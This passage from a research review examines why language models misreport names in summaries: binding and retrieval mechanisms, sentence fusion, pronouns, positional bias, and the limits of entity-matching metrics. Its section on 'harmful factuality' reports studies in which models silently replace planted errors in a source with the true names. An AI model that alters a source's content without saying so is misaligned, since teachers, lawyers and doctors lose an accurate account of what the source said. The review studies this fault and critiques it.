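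*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes tests in which context had the least influence on models' answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance to the context better than the popularity of the entity did. This is a problem for anyone who supplies a document in case the model's knowledge is out of date.

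### Correcting the source without being asked

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, measured how often a model overrides a source when it summarises or rephrases one, which these question-answering tests do not measure. In their opening example, a student essay describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. When a teacher asks for a summary, the model corrects this to a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, which hides the student's mistake.

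For the experiment, they took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names in them by two methods.

- The *noise method* starts from a name's vector v in the language model BERT and adds random noise to it: v′ = v + α·δ. Here δ is a random vector and α, usually 0.1, sets the amount of noise. The word in BERT's vocabulary whose vector points in the direction closest to v′ becomes the new name. "Einstein" might turn into "Bohr".
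- The *prompt method* has GPT-4o choose a replacement of the same type and similar length that is not a synonym, as when "Albert Einstein" becomes "Isaac Newton".

Eight models then summarised and rephrased the altered texts. A program searched each output for the true name and the altered one, and recorded a harmful correction if it found only the true name. The other possible outcomes were only the altered name, both names, or neither.

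For 68% to 85% of the altered names, the summary contained neither the original name nor its replacement, because summaries leave most things out. The table therefore gives the correction rate both as a share of all altered names, as Li and colleagues report it, and as a share of those for which the summary contains at least one of the two names, which can be calculated from their other figures.

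| Model | Noise method: all names | Noise method: names mentioned | Prompt method: all names | Prompt method: names mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 25% | 1.9% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 13% | 1.5% | 6% |
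| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

Larger models generally restored the true name more often. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater knowledge of the world, which fits what Longpre and colleagues found with T5. The trend is clearest with the noise method, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama corrected about 20% of the names it mentioned and the 1-billion-parameter version only 6%. The one large exception is OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model that restored the true name most often under both methods. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that reasoning models are more robust to this error.

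The noise method produced more corrections than the prompt method for every model. One likely reason is that its replacements are cruder, since it can turn a full name into a single word. This would fit the finding that models are less likely to reproduce implausible substitutions than plausible ones. However, adding more noise made little difference. GPT-4.1's correction rate rose only from 5.88% to 6.25% when the noise level α increased from 0.1 to 0.3, and the change was not statistically significant.

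The position of an altered name in the text appeared to strongly affect whether GPT-4o corrected it. With the noise method, the model corrected 11.81% of altered names from the first quarter of a text, 2.35% from the middle half and 0.97% from the last quarter. It corrected 20.51% of altered names that were central to the topic. Li and colleagues suggest that models may attend more to the beginning of a text, or that the most important information comes first in Wikipedia articles.

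Most of the difference arises because summaries leave out more names from later in the text. GPT-4o's summaries omitted 71% of the altered names from the first quarter but 95% of those from the last. Among the names that the summaries did mention, GPT-4o corrected about 41% from the first quarter, 31% from the middle and 21% from the end, which reduces the gap from twelvefold to twofold. When GPT-4o rephrased the texts, which requires keeping most of the content, the correction rates were 17.98%, 16.55% and 13.67%.

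Li and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o test with the prompt method after excluding names that occur several times in a text, and the rate for the first quarter fell from 4.39% to 1.67%. It was still the highest of the three, so they conclude that the trend holds. It is unclear from the paper whether they altered every mention of a repeated name or only the first. If later mentions kept the true name, the model copied some of its "corrections" from the source.

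Li and colleagues also gave the models questions with two possible answers, the true name and the altered one, and told them to answer from the text. They used only questions the model had answered correctly from the original text. GPT-4.1 chose the altered name 64% of the time with the prompt method and 40% with the noise method. These figures are far below the 94% to 100% in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, possibly in part because the true name was one of the options here, whereas the other test did not show the models the answer they had learned.

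The researchers reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, by telling the models to "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text" and not to use their internal knowledge. With the noise method, this instruction cut the rate of correction in summaries by about half for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from over 5% to below 2.5%.

The study's limits affect how far its results apply to other settings. It searched for exact strings, so it misses true names that a model restored in another form, such as a surname alone. All the texts came from Wikipedia, which models have usually seen in training, so the models knew the facts unusually well. They would have much less to recall about a private contract or a patient's notes. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The texts were also full of planted errors, so the rates don't show how often a model changes a name in an ordinary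 document.

### Features that mark a name as familiar

Interpretability research, which studies the internal computations of models, has identified part of the mechanism that controls whether a model uses stored facts. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few "features". Each feature is a fixed direction in the vector space, and many correspond to something a person can recognise.

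Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types, and the researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1.

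To test whether the features affect behaviour, they added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the model's internal vector x at the name:

x′ = x + α·d

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about entities it didn't know. It could also make the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, and in one case the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

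The features appear to work partly through attention. Certain attention heads (components that each compute attention separately) move an entity's attributes to the place where the model writes its answer. These heads attend more to a known name than to an unknown one, and changing the features raised or lowered that attention.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has a related mechanism. Its "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar entities suppress them. The model can therefore answer wrongly when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name was familiar, the model named a famous paper that he did not write.

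All these tests used questions without a source, so they explain invention from memory better than they explain unfaithful summaries. When a source is present, a model can report that Dana Reyes sued Martin Cole without any stored information about her. A familiar name might still cause errors by triggering stored attributes that conflict with those in the text, as in the Confucius example, but Ferrando and colleagues did not test this. The nationality experiment suggests that familiarity isn't necessary, because names from outside Wikipedia triggered false nationalities too.

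Research on models that do have a source points to two other failures. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, drawing on research by Sun and colleagues, describes attention heads that fail to carry information from the source to the output, and feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately) that overwrite it with stored knowledge. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to detect answers that are unfaithful to the supplied passages, but a feature that predicts an error does not necessarily cause it.

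### Are true but unsupported names errors?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should ever add a correct name that the source does not contain. Cao and colleagues defend additions like those in the Juncker summary, and developed a method that uses a model's probabilities to separate true additions from false ones. Li and colleagues consider a silent correction harmful even though the result is true.

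The two groups mostly have different cases in mind. A model that adds Juncker's office and first name goes beyond the article without contradicting it, whereas one that makes Confucius Chinese reverses a statement in the source. One can consistently welcome the first change and object to the second.

Even additions are risky, because readers cannot tell the true ones from the false ones. Cao and colleagues found 862 unsupported entities in BART's summaries, excluding those that misused something in the article, and 441 of them were true. The other 421 were false or impossible to verify, so a reader who trusted every added name would be misled about half the time. Maynez and colleagues found a lower share of true additions in older models, though they counted all kinds of content, not only names.

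The case for additions is strongest in a news digest for the general public, where readers may not recognise "Mr Juncker" and the publisher can check the full name. It is much weaker when the reader needs to know exactly what the source contains, including its errors. A lawyer reading a summary of a witness statement needs to know that the witness named the wrong street. A doctor reviewing a record needs to see that it lists the wrong drug, and a teacher marking an essay needs to see the student's errors. In retrieval-augmented generation, a silent correction also means that the answer no longer matches the document it cites.

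Corrections are riskiest where the facts may have changed since the model's training. If a company appointed a new chief executive last week, a model that "corrects" the announcement will replace the new name with the old one. Models are also least likely to follow the context on facts that change over time.

A model could stay faithful to the source and still correct an error by reporting what the source contains and marking its own correction separately. The models that Li and colleagues tested rarely included both names. With the noise method, GPT-4o's summaries contained both the altered and the true name in 0.65% of cases, and silently replaced the altered name with the true one in 5.35%. Even the visible corrections did not always make clear what the source contained. In one example, the source called Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, and the output stated that it was "Mount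 Everest, not Kilimanjaro", without attributing the mistake to the source.

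## Why do models swap, invert or repeat names that the source does contain?

A model can attach a name to the wrong action even when the source contains all the names. It has to keep track of which name goes with which fact, and experiments on short artificial texts show that these links blur when a text lists many similar items. In actual summaries, researchers have found wrong names and roles where a model merges two sentences, uses a pronoun or reports who did what in a conversation. Blurred links may cause these errors, but no study seems to have shown that they do.

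### How a model links a name to a fact

A person can easily answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A model can't answer it from facts learned in training, because the names and foods are arbitrary. It has to link each name to a food while processing the text, store that link, called a binding, in the tokens' vectors, and retrieve it to answer the question.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models solve this problem with labels, which they call binding IDs. For Pete and Ann, the procedure would be:

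1. The model attaches one label to "Pete" and "jam".
2. It attaches a different label to "Ann" and "pie".
3. At the question, it finds the label on "pie" and retrieves the name with the matching label, "Ann".

Each label is itself a vector, and the model adds it to the vector for the word:

vector at "Ann" = f(Ann) + b₂

vector at "pie" = g(pie) + b′₂

Here f and g represent the words themselves, and b₂ and b′₂ are the name and food versions of the second label.

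To test this, the researchers exchanged labels inside LLaMA-30B, an early open-weight model from Meta. A typical text placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name each person's city. The model was right at least 99% of the time. When the researchers exchanged only the labels on the two countries, accuracy fell to 3% or less, because the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging the labels on the people as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same size instead had almost no effect.

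A fault in the labels is therefore enough to cause a swap, even when the model has represented every name correctly. Feng and Steinhardt also varied the distance between the labels of two pairs in LLaMA-13B. When the labels nearly coincided, accuracy dropped to about 50%, the same as guessing between two answers. A text with many pairs needs many labels, so two of them are more likely to be too close.

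*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the retrieval step in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In the test stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink, and a question asks what one of them believes a container holds. The model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. At each drink, it stores the drink's own number (the *payload*) with the numbers of the matching character and container (the *address*). At the question, it builds a *pointer* from the character and container mentioned there. In the first lookback, attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink's number. A second lookback uses that number to retrieve the word for the drink.

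If this is right, there should be a stage at which the model has retrieved "second drink" but not yet "coffee". To test this, the researchers copied the vector at the last token from one story into another. The right answer was "tea", the first drink, in the story that supplied the vector, and "coffee", the second drink, in the story that received it. When they copied the vector at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the receiving story. Beyond layer 56, it answered "tea". "Beer" was wrong for both stories, which is strong evidence that the vector in the middle layers encodes a drink's place in the order rather than the word itself. The model normally answered all 80 test stories correctly, so the experiment is better evidence of how retrieval works than of why it fails.

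### Three ways to retrieve a name

Order of appearance is a good guide when a text has two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 pairs and found that models combine three mechanisms.

- The *positional* mechanism finds the place of the relevant clause in the list and takes the answer from there. "Pie" is in the second clause, so the answer to "Who loves pie?" is the name in the second clause.
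- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the word in the question and takes whatever the text links to it. "What does Ann love?" leads to the clause about Ann, and so to "pie".
- The *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer that leads straight back to the answer. As the model processes "Ann loves pie", it copies a pointer to "Ann" onto "pie". The question "Who loves pie?" picks up this pointer, which leads to "Ann".

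The reflexive mechanism is useful because attention in these models works only backwards. When the model processes "Ann", the word "pie" has not appeared yet, so a lexical search for "pie" can't find anything about it in the vector for "Ann".

In an ordinary text, all three mechanisms lead to the same word, so the model's answer alone can't show which mechanism produced it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of texts in which each mechanism would lead to a different word.

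| | Original text | Paired text |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the paired text and took its vector at the last token, just before the layer where it retrieves the answer. They then put that vector in the same place while the model processed the original text, a technique called activation patching. The new answer reveals which mechanism was in control:

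- "Jam" indicates the positional mechanism, because the paired question concerned the second clause and the original has jam there.
- "Ale" indicates the lexical mechanism, because the paired question was about Ann, who loves ale in the original.
- "Pie" indicates the reflexive mechanism, because the pointer led to "pie", which the original also contains.
- "Tea" means that the patch had no effect.

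"Pie" was also the right answer to the paired question, so the vector might have contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To rule this out, the researchers changed the paired answer to "cod", which the original text does not contain. If the vector already contained the answer, the model would have output "cod", but it did not. It output "cod" only when they patched one layer later, after retrieval.

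The study covered nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine were tested on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival, and two of the models were tested on all ten tasks. The results showed a consistent pattern in which, with 20 clauses, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers from Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions, and most of these came from clauses near the one that the positional mechanism indicated. The lexical mechanism did most to compensate when the answer came last in its clause, and the reflexive mechanism when it came first.

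Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this in a formula that gives each clause i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

The letters p, l and r stand for the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate, and the w terms are weights. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support exactly one clause. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greater in the middle of the list. The clause next to the right one would get about 14% as much positional support as the right one if σ were 0.5, and about 88% if σ were 2. The formula reproduced Gemma's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all clauses as equally likely.

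The 20% figure comes from tests in which the researchers forced the mechanisms to disagree, so it is not an error rate. When they made the positional mechanism agree with either the lexical or the reflexive one, Gemma consistently gave the right answer. Errors should become likely only when the sharper lexical and reflexive signals fail as well. When the researchers simulated this failure by removing the words those signals led to, the model relied on position alone, and its answers scattered around the clause that the positional mechanism indicated.

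### Sources with many similar people

Suppose a council report lists 20 residents, each with a different objection to a building plan. If the experiments are a good guide, a model summarising the report should make most of its swaps in the middle of the list, and tend to credit a resident with the objection of someone nearby in the list. The number of residents should matter more than the length of the report. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the 20-item list, the results stayed close to those without padding.

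The lexical mechanism depends on distinctive words, so it could also be weaker in real documents. Every name and object in the experiments was different, so each identified a single clause, but in the council report two residents might be called Smith and five might object to traffic.

Extending these findings from template tasks to real summaries is an inference that no published study seems to have tested. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made their texts somewhat more natural by varying the wording and adding filler, and still found the three mechanisms. But their models always answered an explicit question about one item. In a summary, the model has to choose both the facts and the names, without a question such as "Who objected to the traffic?" to guide it.

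The account suggests why a single wrong retrieval could lead to either a repeated name or a role inversion. Suppose a model summarising the invented lawsuit begins with "Cole" instead of "Reyes". If it then correctly retrieves the person sued, it writes "Cole sued Cole". But such sentences are rare in training text, so the model may write a different name after "sued", most likely "Reyes", which inverts the roles.

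### Links that a model stores but does not use

The patching experiments create errors artificially, but Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied errors that models made unaided, though still on an artificial task. Each text paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens as a distraction and asked for the action that went with one noun. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's internal vector.

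When a model answered wrongly, the probe was still right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions. So the vector contained the correct link for at least some of the errors. That link was also usable, since pushing the vector towards the probe's answer in a similar task raised accuracy in all eight models tried, by 17 percentage points on average, and repaired more errors than a random push of the same size. The 16 models in the main test were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 97.9% of the questions correctly, so simple lists of eight pairs are no longer much of a challenge even for mid-sized models.

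*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) showed that a model's vectors at one character's description also contain information about the previous character. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a probe can read Alice's height from the tokens about Bob. The model uses this second copy to answer "Who came after Alice?", but it uses the tokens about Alice to answer "Who is tall?"

This limitation should matter when a sentence forces a model to store two links at one word, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." Bogdan and Lindsey followed this with a sentence in which Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks, then asked models to complete statements such as "Bob is the one who prepares". Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent errors. A model could reach 75% accuracy by storing one of the two links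 at each object and guessing the other, so even that score would not show that it had understood the sentences.

When the researchers split the text into four plain sentences, most models were nearly perfect. The models also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets a model store each link at a different name. These controls make it unlikely that the verbs or the number of people confused the models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models at the time, mostly succeeded on the original wording too. The models had to give the object immediately, so the test does not show how the weaker ones would do if they could reason first.

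News reports can contain the same construction, as in "Reyes sued and Shah defended Cole". The two verbs have different subjects but share the object "Cole", and a model that stores only one of the links may later swap the claimant and the lawyer.

### Copying the wrong name, or the same name twice

Before large pretrained models, many summarisation systems had an explicit copying mechanism. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, introduced the best-known version, the pointer-generator network. At each step it either generates a word from a fixed vocabulary or copies one from the source, and the probability of writing the word w combines both routes:

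P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · Σ aᵢ

Here p_gen is the probability of generating, P_vocab is the model's distribution over its vocabulary, and aᵢ is the attention on position i of the source. The sum includes every position where w occurs. In See and colleagues' tests, p_gen averaged 0.17, so the model mostly copied.

Copying words from the source prevents swaps that occur because the correct name is outside the model's vocabulary. In an article about the tennis player Andy Murray's win over Dominic Thiem, "Thiem" was outside the vocabulary. A baseline without copying could not write it and gave the loser's surname as "Bedene", another player in the article. The pointer-generator copied "Thiem" correctly.

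But the formula has no term for a name's role. Suppose the network is about to write the first word of a summary of the lawsuit, with p_gen at 0.2 and almost no probability of generating any of the names. "Reyes" occurs once in the source and receives 0.35 of the attention. "Cole" occurs twice and receives 0.25 and 0.20. The probability of writing "Reyes" is 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, and the probability of writing "Cole" is 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. The network would therefore write "Cole" as the person suing, although "Reyes" was the single most attended word. This is a deduction from the formula, but it fits the human count by Maynez and colleagues, in which the pointer-generator misused source content more often than any other model.

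The paper includes an example of a similar failure with a place. The article reports that Nigeria's president-elect, Muhammadu Buhari, planned to fight corruption in the country and curb violence in the northeast. The pointer-generator wrote that he would "fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". This summary attaches the location to the wrong plan, although See and colleagues describe it as accurate apart from repetition.

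Repetition was the network's most visible fault. If attention returns to the same part of the source, the network copies the same words again. See and colleagues countered this by keeping a running total of past attention, cᵢ, for each source position, and adding a penalty to the training loss:

coverage loss = Σ min(aᵢ, cᵢ)

If the first step puts attention of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three words and the second step repeats this pattern, the penalty is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1. If attention instead moves to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the penalty is only 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. After extra training with this penalty, which made up about 1% of total training, the network repeated phrases about as rarely as human summaries do. Supplying the running total without the penalty did not reduce repetition.

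The coverage loss discourages repeated attention to the same position, but this does not necessarily prevent a model from duplicating an entity. "Cole" appears at two positions in the lawsuit item, so a network could copy the first for one role and the second for the other with little penalty.

Current language models do not use this architecture, and much less is known about how often they duplicate entities. Even the large count by Zhou and colleagues does not report duplication separately, and published examples such as the Parler summary come from older systems. A current model could in principle still duplicate an entity by wrongly retrieving a name that the sentence already uses.

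### Merging sentences about different people

A summary often has to combine facts from two sentences, which researchers call sentence fusion. In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to judge 500 fused sentences from five systems and 100 from human-written summaries. The workers found 38.3% of the systems' sentences unfaithful to the article. The error rate depended strongly on how the sentence joined its two source sentences.

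| Method of fusion | Unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Joins a part of each sentence, of similar length | 17% |
| Joins a part of each sentence, one longer than the other | 31% |
| Replaces one description of an entity with another | 47% |
| Any other method | 75% |

Replacing one description with another is risky because both must refer to the same entity. *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (2020) gives the example of "Allan Donald" and "The 48-year-old former Test paceman", which share no words but refer to the same cricketer. A model that fails to link the two may treat him as two people. Linking descriptions too freely can also merge two people into one, as in the Parler summary. According to *Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (2020), summarisation systems of the time largely ignored such links.

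A comparison of two systems supports this explanation. Bottom-Up was closely based on the pointer-generator but used a separate component to select which words to copy. Only 56.9% of its fused sentences were faithful, compared with 76.9% for the pointer-generator. Lebanoff and colleagues suggest that Bottom-Up selected important fragments that did not belong together. The pointer-generator also ran less risk of such errors because it fused sources in only 6% of its summary sentences, compared with 32% in summaries written by people.

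These percentages are approximate because the crowdworkers often disagreed and rejected 11.6% of the human-written sentences, some perhaps by mistake. All five systems predate the pretrained models in FRANK, so the figures are evidence of which operations are difficult, not of current error rates.

### Pronouns and speakers

A pronoun adds a step to working out who did what. To use the sentence "She denied the claim", a model must connect the denial to "she" and "she" to Shah, and a mistake at either step attributes the denial to someone else.

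Conversations are full of such chains, because "I" and "you" change their meaning with every speaker. *Controllable Neural Dialogue Summarization with Personal Named Entity Planning* (Liu and Chen, 2021) shows a chat summary in which a model wrote "she texted Larry last time at the park". "She" refers to Amanda, but in the chat Larry had called Betty. The model turned Larry from the caller into the recipient, put Amanda in his place, and changed the call to a text.

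Liu and Chen report that many errors came from wrongly assigned pronouns, but they did not count these errors. They note that important information in a conversation is scattered across speakers and turns, often in incomplete sentences. In one of their examples, a woman tells a friend about a couple who split up and about the wife's new partner, and an accurate summary depends on identifying which man each "he" refers to.

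The way models represent speakers may add to the difficulty. Bogdan and Lindsey had a user and an assistant take turns describing characters, and found that Qwen3-32B's vectors distinguished characters the current speaker had mentioned from those the other speaker had mentioned. They found no fixed place in the vectors for what the user or the assistant had said. A summary has to identify speakers by name, so a model would have to convert these relative labels into names. Whether it makes mistakes in doing so is untested.

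### The middle of long inputs

Position also affects how faithfully models summarise long inputs. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) collected summaries of six sets of long texts from models including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Each input was either a group of documents or the sections of a single long document. An automatic checker, MiniCheck, compared each summary sentence with each document, and the researchers assigned the sentence to the document that best supported it. This let them distinguish misreporting a document from omitting it.

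On some of the sets, summaries were most faithful to the beginning and end of the input and least faithful to the middle. On others, they were most faithful to the beginning. The content could explain part of this, since the middle of a scientific paper may be harder to summarise than its introduction. But when the researchers reordered the documents, summaries became less faithful if the most important documents were in the middle. Adding documents reduced faithfulness up to a point, then it rose again as the models concentrated on the end of the input.

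MiniCheck performs poorly on long summaries. Across eight sets of human labels, the average of its accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones was 63.3%, where guessing would give 50%. It checked each document separately, so the order of the documents could not bias it. The accuracy of a GPT-4o-based checker that received the whole input at once changed by up to 7.8 points when the researchers rearranged the documents.

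The scores cover every kind of unfaithful statement, so they do not show that names go wrong in the middle. Names can also go wrong at the beginning, where GPT-4o most often replaced altered names with the true ones. Still, the weak middle resembles what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in lists. When they added up to 10,000 tokens of filler to one of their tasks, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first item. They suggest that this could explain why models make poor use of the middle of long texts. In the summaries that Wan and colleagues studied, however, longer inputs usually also contained more people, events and claims to keep apart. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to count swapped names while independently varying the length of the source and the number of similar people.

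## Can an error be caught by matching names against the source?

A program that looks up each name in the source can detect the invented "Daniel Frost", but not the reversal in "Cole sued Reyes". It also rejects some correct names because they appear in a different form in the source. Comparing pairs of words, or facts split into subject, relation and object, catches some swaps but also penalises faithful rewording. Translation researchers have trained models to score whole sentences, but those scores have often changed too little when a name was wrong.

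### Entity precision

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, proposed the standard measure, which they call precision-source:

entity precision = names in the summary that match the source / all names in the summary

A program called a named-entity recogniser finds the names. Nan and colleagues leave out dates, times and numbers because these vary too much in form to match reliably.

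Two companion measures compare the summary with a human-written reference. Precision-target is the share of the summary's names that also occur in the reference, and recall-target is the number of those matching names divided by the number of names in the reference. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). With "Reyes sued Cole" as the reference, the five wrong summaries of the lawsuit score as follows.

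| Summary | Precision-source | Precision-target | Recall-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reyes sued Daniel Frost." | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Shah sued Cole." | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Cole sued Reyes." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Cole sued Cole." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Reyes sued Cole. She denied the claim." | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Entity precision detects only the name that isn't in the source. The reference also lowers the scores of "Shah sued Cole", but it would lower those of the faithful summary "Shah denied the claim" even further, to 0 on both measures, because the reference doesn't mention Shah. If the program counted each distinct name only once, recall-target for "Cole sued Cole" would fall to 1/2, but the inversion would still score 1 on all three measures.

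Nan and colleagues knew of this gap and left relation errors for future work. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) adds that a single overlap score ignores the type of entity and the severity of the error, so a wrong city lowers the score as much as a wrong defendant.

### Testing the measure against human judgement

Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, turned entity precision into a risk score called NEHR:

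NEHR = (1 − entity precision) × 100

The summary "Reyes sued Daniel Frost" has a NEHR of 50, and the other four wrong summaries score 0. NEHR also counts quantities as entities, which Nan and colleagues do not.

To test whether unmatched names are errors, they used BART to generate 77 summaries of each CNN/DailyMail test article and kept the one that overlapped most with the reference. They then picked 50 summaries that each contained at least one name with an exact match in the article and at least one without. Three annotators judged 145 names of each kind. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

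| Relation to the article | Names | Used correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 145 | 90% |
| Variant of a name in the article | about 86 | 90% |
| Absent, but a reader could infer it | about 17 | 88% |
| Absent, and a reader could not infer it | about 42 | Hallucinated |

Akani and colleagues conclude that 71% of the names outside the article were hallucinations, which supports the measure, but that figure depends on first recognising variants of names that do appear in it. Of the 145 names without an exact match, only about 29% were hallucinations, so a program that compared exact strings would raise mostly false alarms.

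The measure also misses errors among the names that do match. Annotators found that 10% of the names from the article, or about 23, appeared in the wrong context. The sample was deliberately chosen to contain many unmatched names, whereas the average NEHR for the whole set of best-overlapping summaries was only 4.6. If the other rates held across that set, 100 names would include about three hallucinations and nearly ten misused names from the article. This rough estimate comes from 50 summaries by an older model, but it suggests that name matching misses most of the wrong names on CNN/DailyMail.

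### Correct names that fail to match

The result also depends on how strictly the program matches names. Nan and colleagues accept a name if any part of it occurs in the source, ignoring capitals and common words such as "the". "Barack Obama" therefore matches "Obama". The same rule accepts "Nigel Goldsmith", which a model produced from the article about Zac Goldsmith. In the lawsuit, it would accept "Dana Cole", which combines parts of the two opponents' names.

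A stricter matching rule can greatly lower the share of names that match in the same texts. Nan and colleagues found that 79% of the names in XSum's reference summaries matched the article, about twice the 39.85% that Xiao and Carenini reported. Nan and colleagues counted about 2.1 names per reference and matched 1.6 of them, while Xiao and Carenini counted 2.7 and matched about 1.1. Counting more kinds of entity could explain the higher total but not the fewer matches, so the matching rules probably differed too. When the two teams built training sets without unmatched names, Nan and colleagues kept 66% of the XSum training pairs and Xiao and Carenini kept 21%.

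Even a loose matching rule fails when two names for the same thing share no words, as with "New York" and "the Big Apple". Researchers also differ on whether to count an inferred place as an error. Akani and colleagues accept "USA" when the source mentions only New York, whereas Xiao and Carenini count "Hampshire" in the Portsmouth summary as an inconsistency.

The recogniser also makes mistakes. If it missed "Daniel Frost" in "Reyes sued Daniel Frost", entity precision would rise from 1/2 to 1, and if it missed "Reyes" instead, the score would fall to 0. Nan and colleagues checked ten XSum references by hand and found no mistakes, but ten references contain only about 20 names, and a recogniser that failed on one name in ten would pass such a check about 12% of the time. Akani and colleagues used FLERT, which has an F1 score of about 91% on a standard test.

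### What normalisation and entity linking repair

Normalisation converts names to a common form so that they can be compared. A program can ignore capitals, remove titles such as "Mr" and expand "WHO" to "World Health Organization". Entity linking goes further by assigning each name to a database entry, so two names match if they are assigned to the same entry.

Matching names can penalize a faithful medical summary for using synonyms, such as "heart attack" where the source has "myocardial infarction". Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, describe an entity score that combines the names shared by the source, the summary and a reference. It gave 0.272 to a faithful summary that used synonyms and 0.298 to one that invented medical conditions. After they linked the terms to UMLS, a database of medical concepts, the faithful summary scored 0.470 and the other 0.345.

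That example was unusually favourable. Across 50 medical articles, linking raised the entity score by only 0.007 on average and by 0.11 at most. The exact values also deserve caution, because one of Katwe and colleagues' case studies reports an entity score of 0.92, but their formula can't give a score above about 0.64. It divides a sum that can't exceed 2e, or about 5.4, by the same sum plus at least 3.

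Linking names to entries can introduce new errors when two people share a name, because the program has to choose between their entries. It also can't detect swapped roles, since "Cole sued Reyes" and "Reyes sued Cole" link to the same two entries.

### Word overlap

ROUGE, the most widely used family of scores for summaries, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. The table gives F1 scores against the reference "Reyes sued Cole". Its last row is a faithful summary in the passive voice.

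| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Reyes sued Daniel Frost." | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| "Shah sued Cole." | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "Cole sued Reyes." | 1 | 0 |
| "Cole sued Cole." | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "Cole was sued by Reyes." | 0.75 | 0 |

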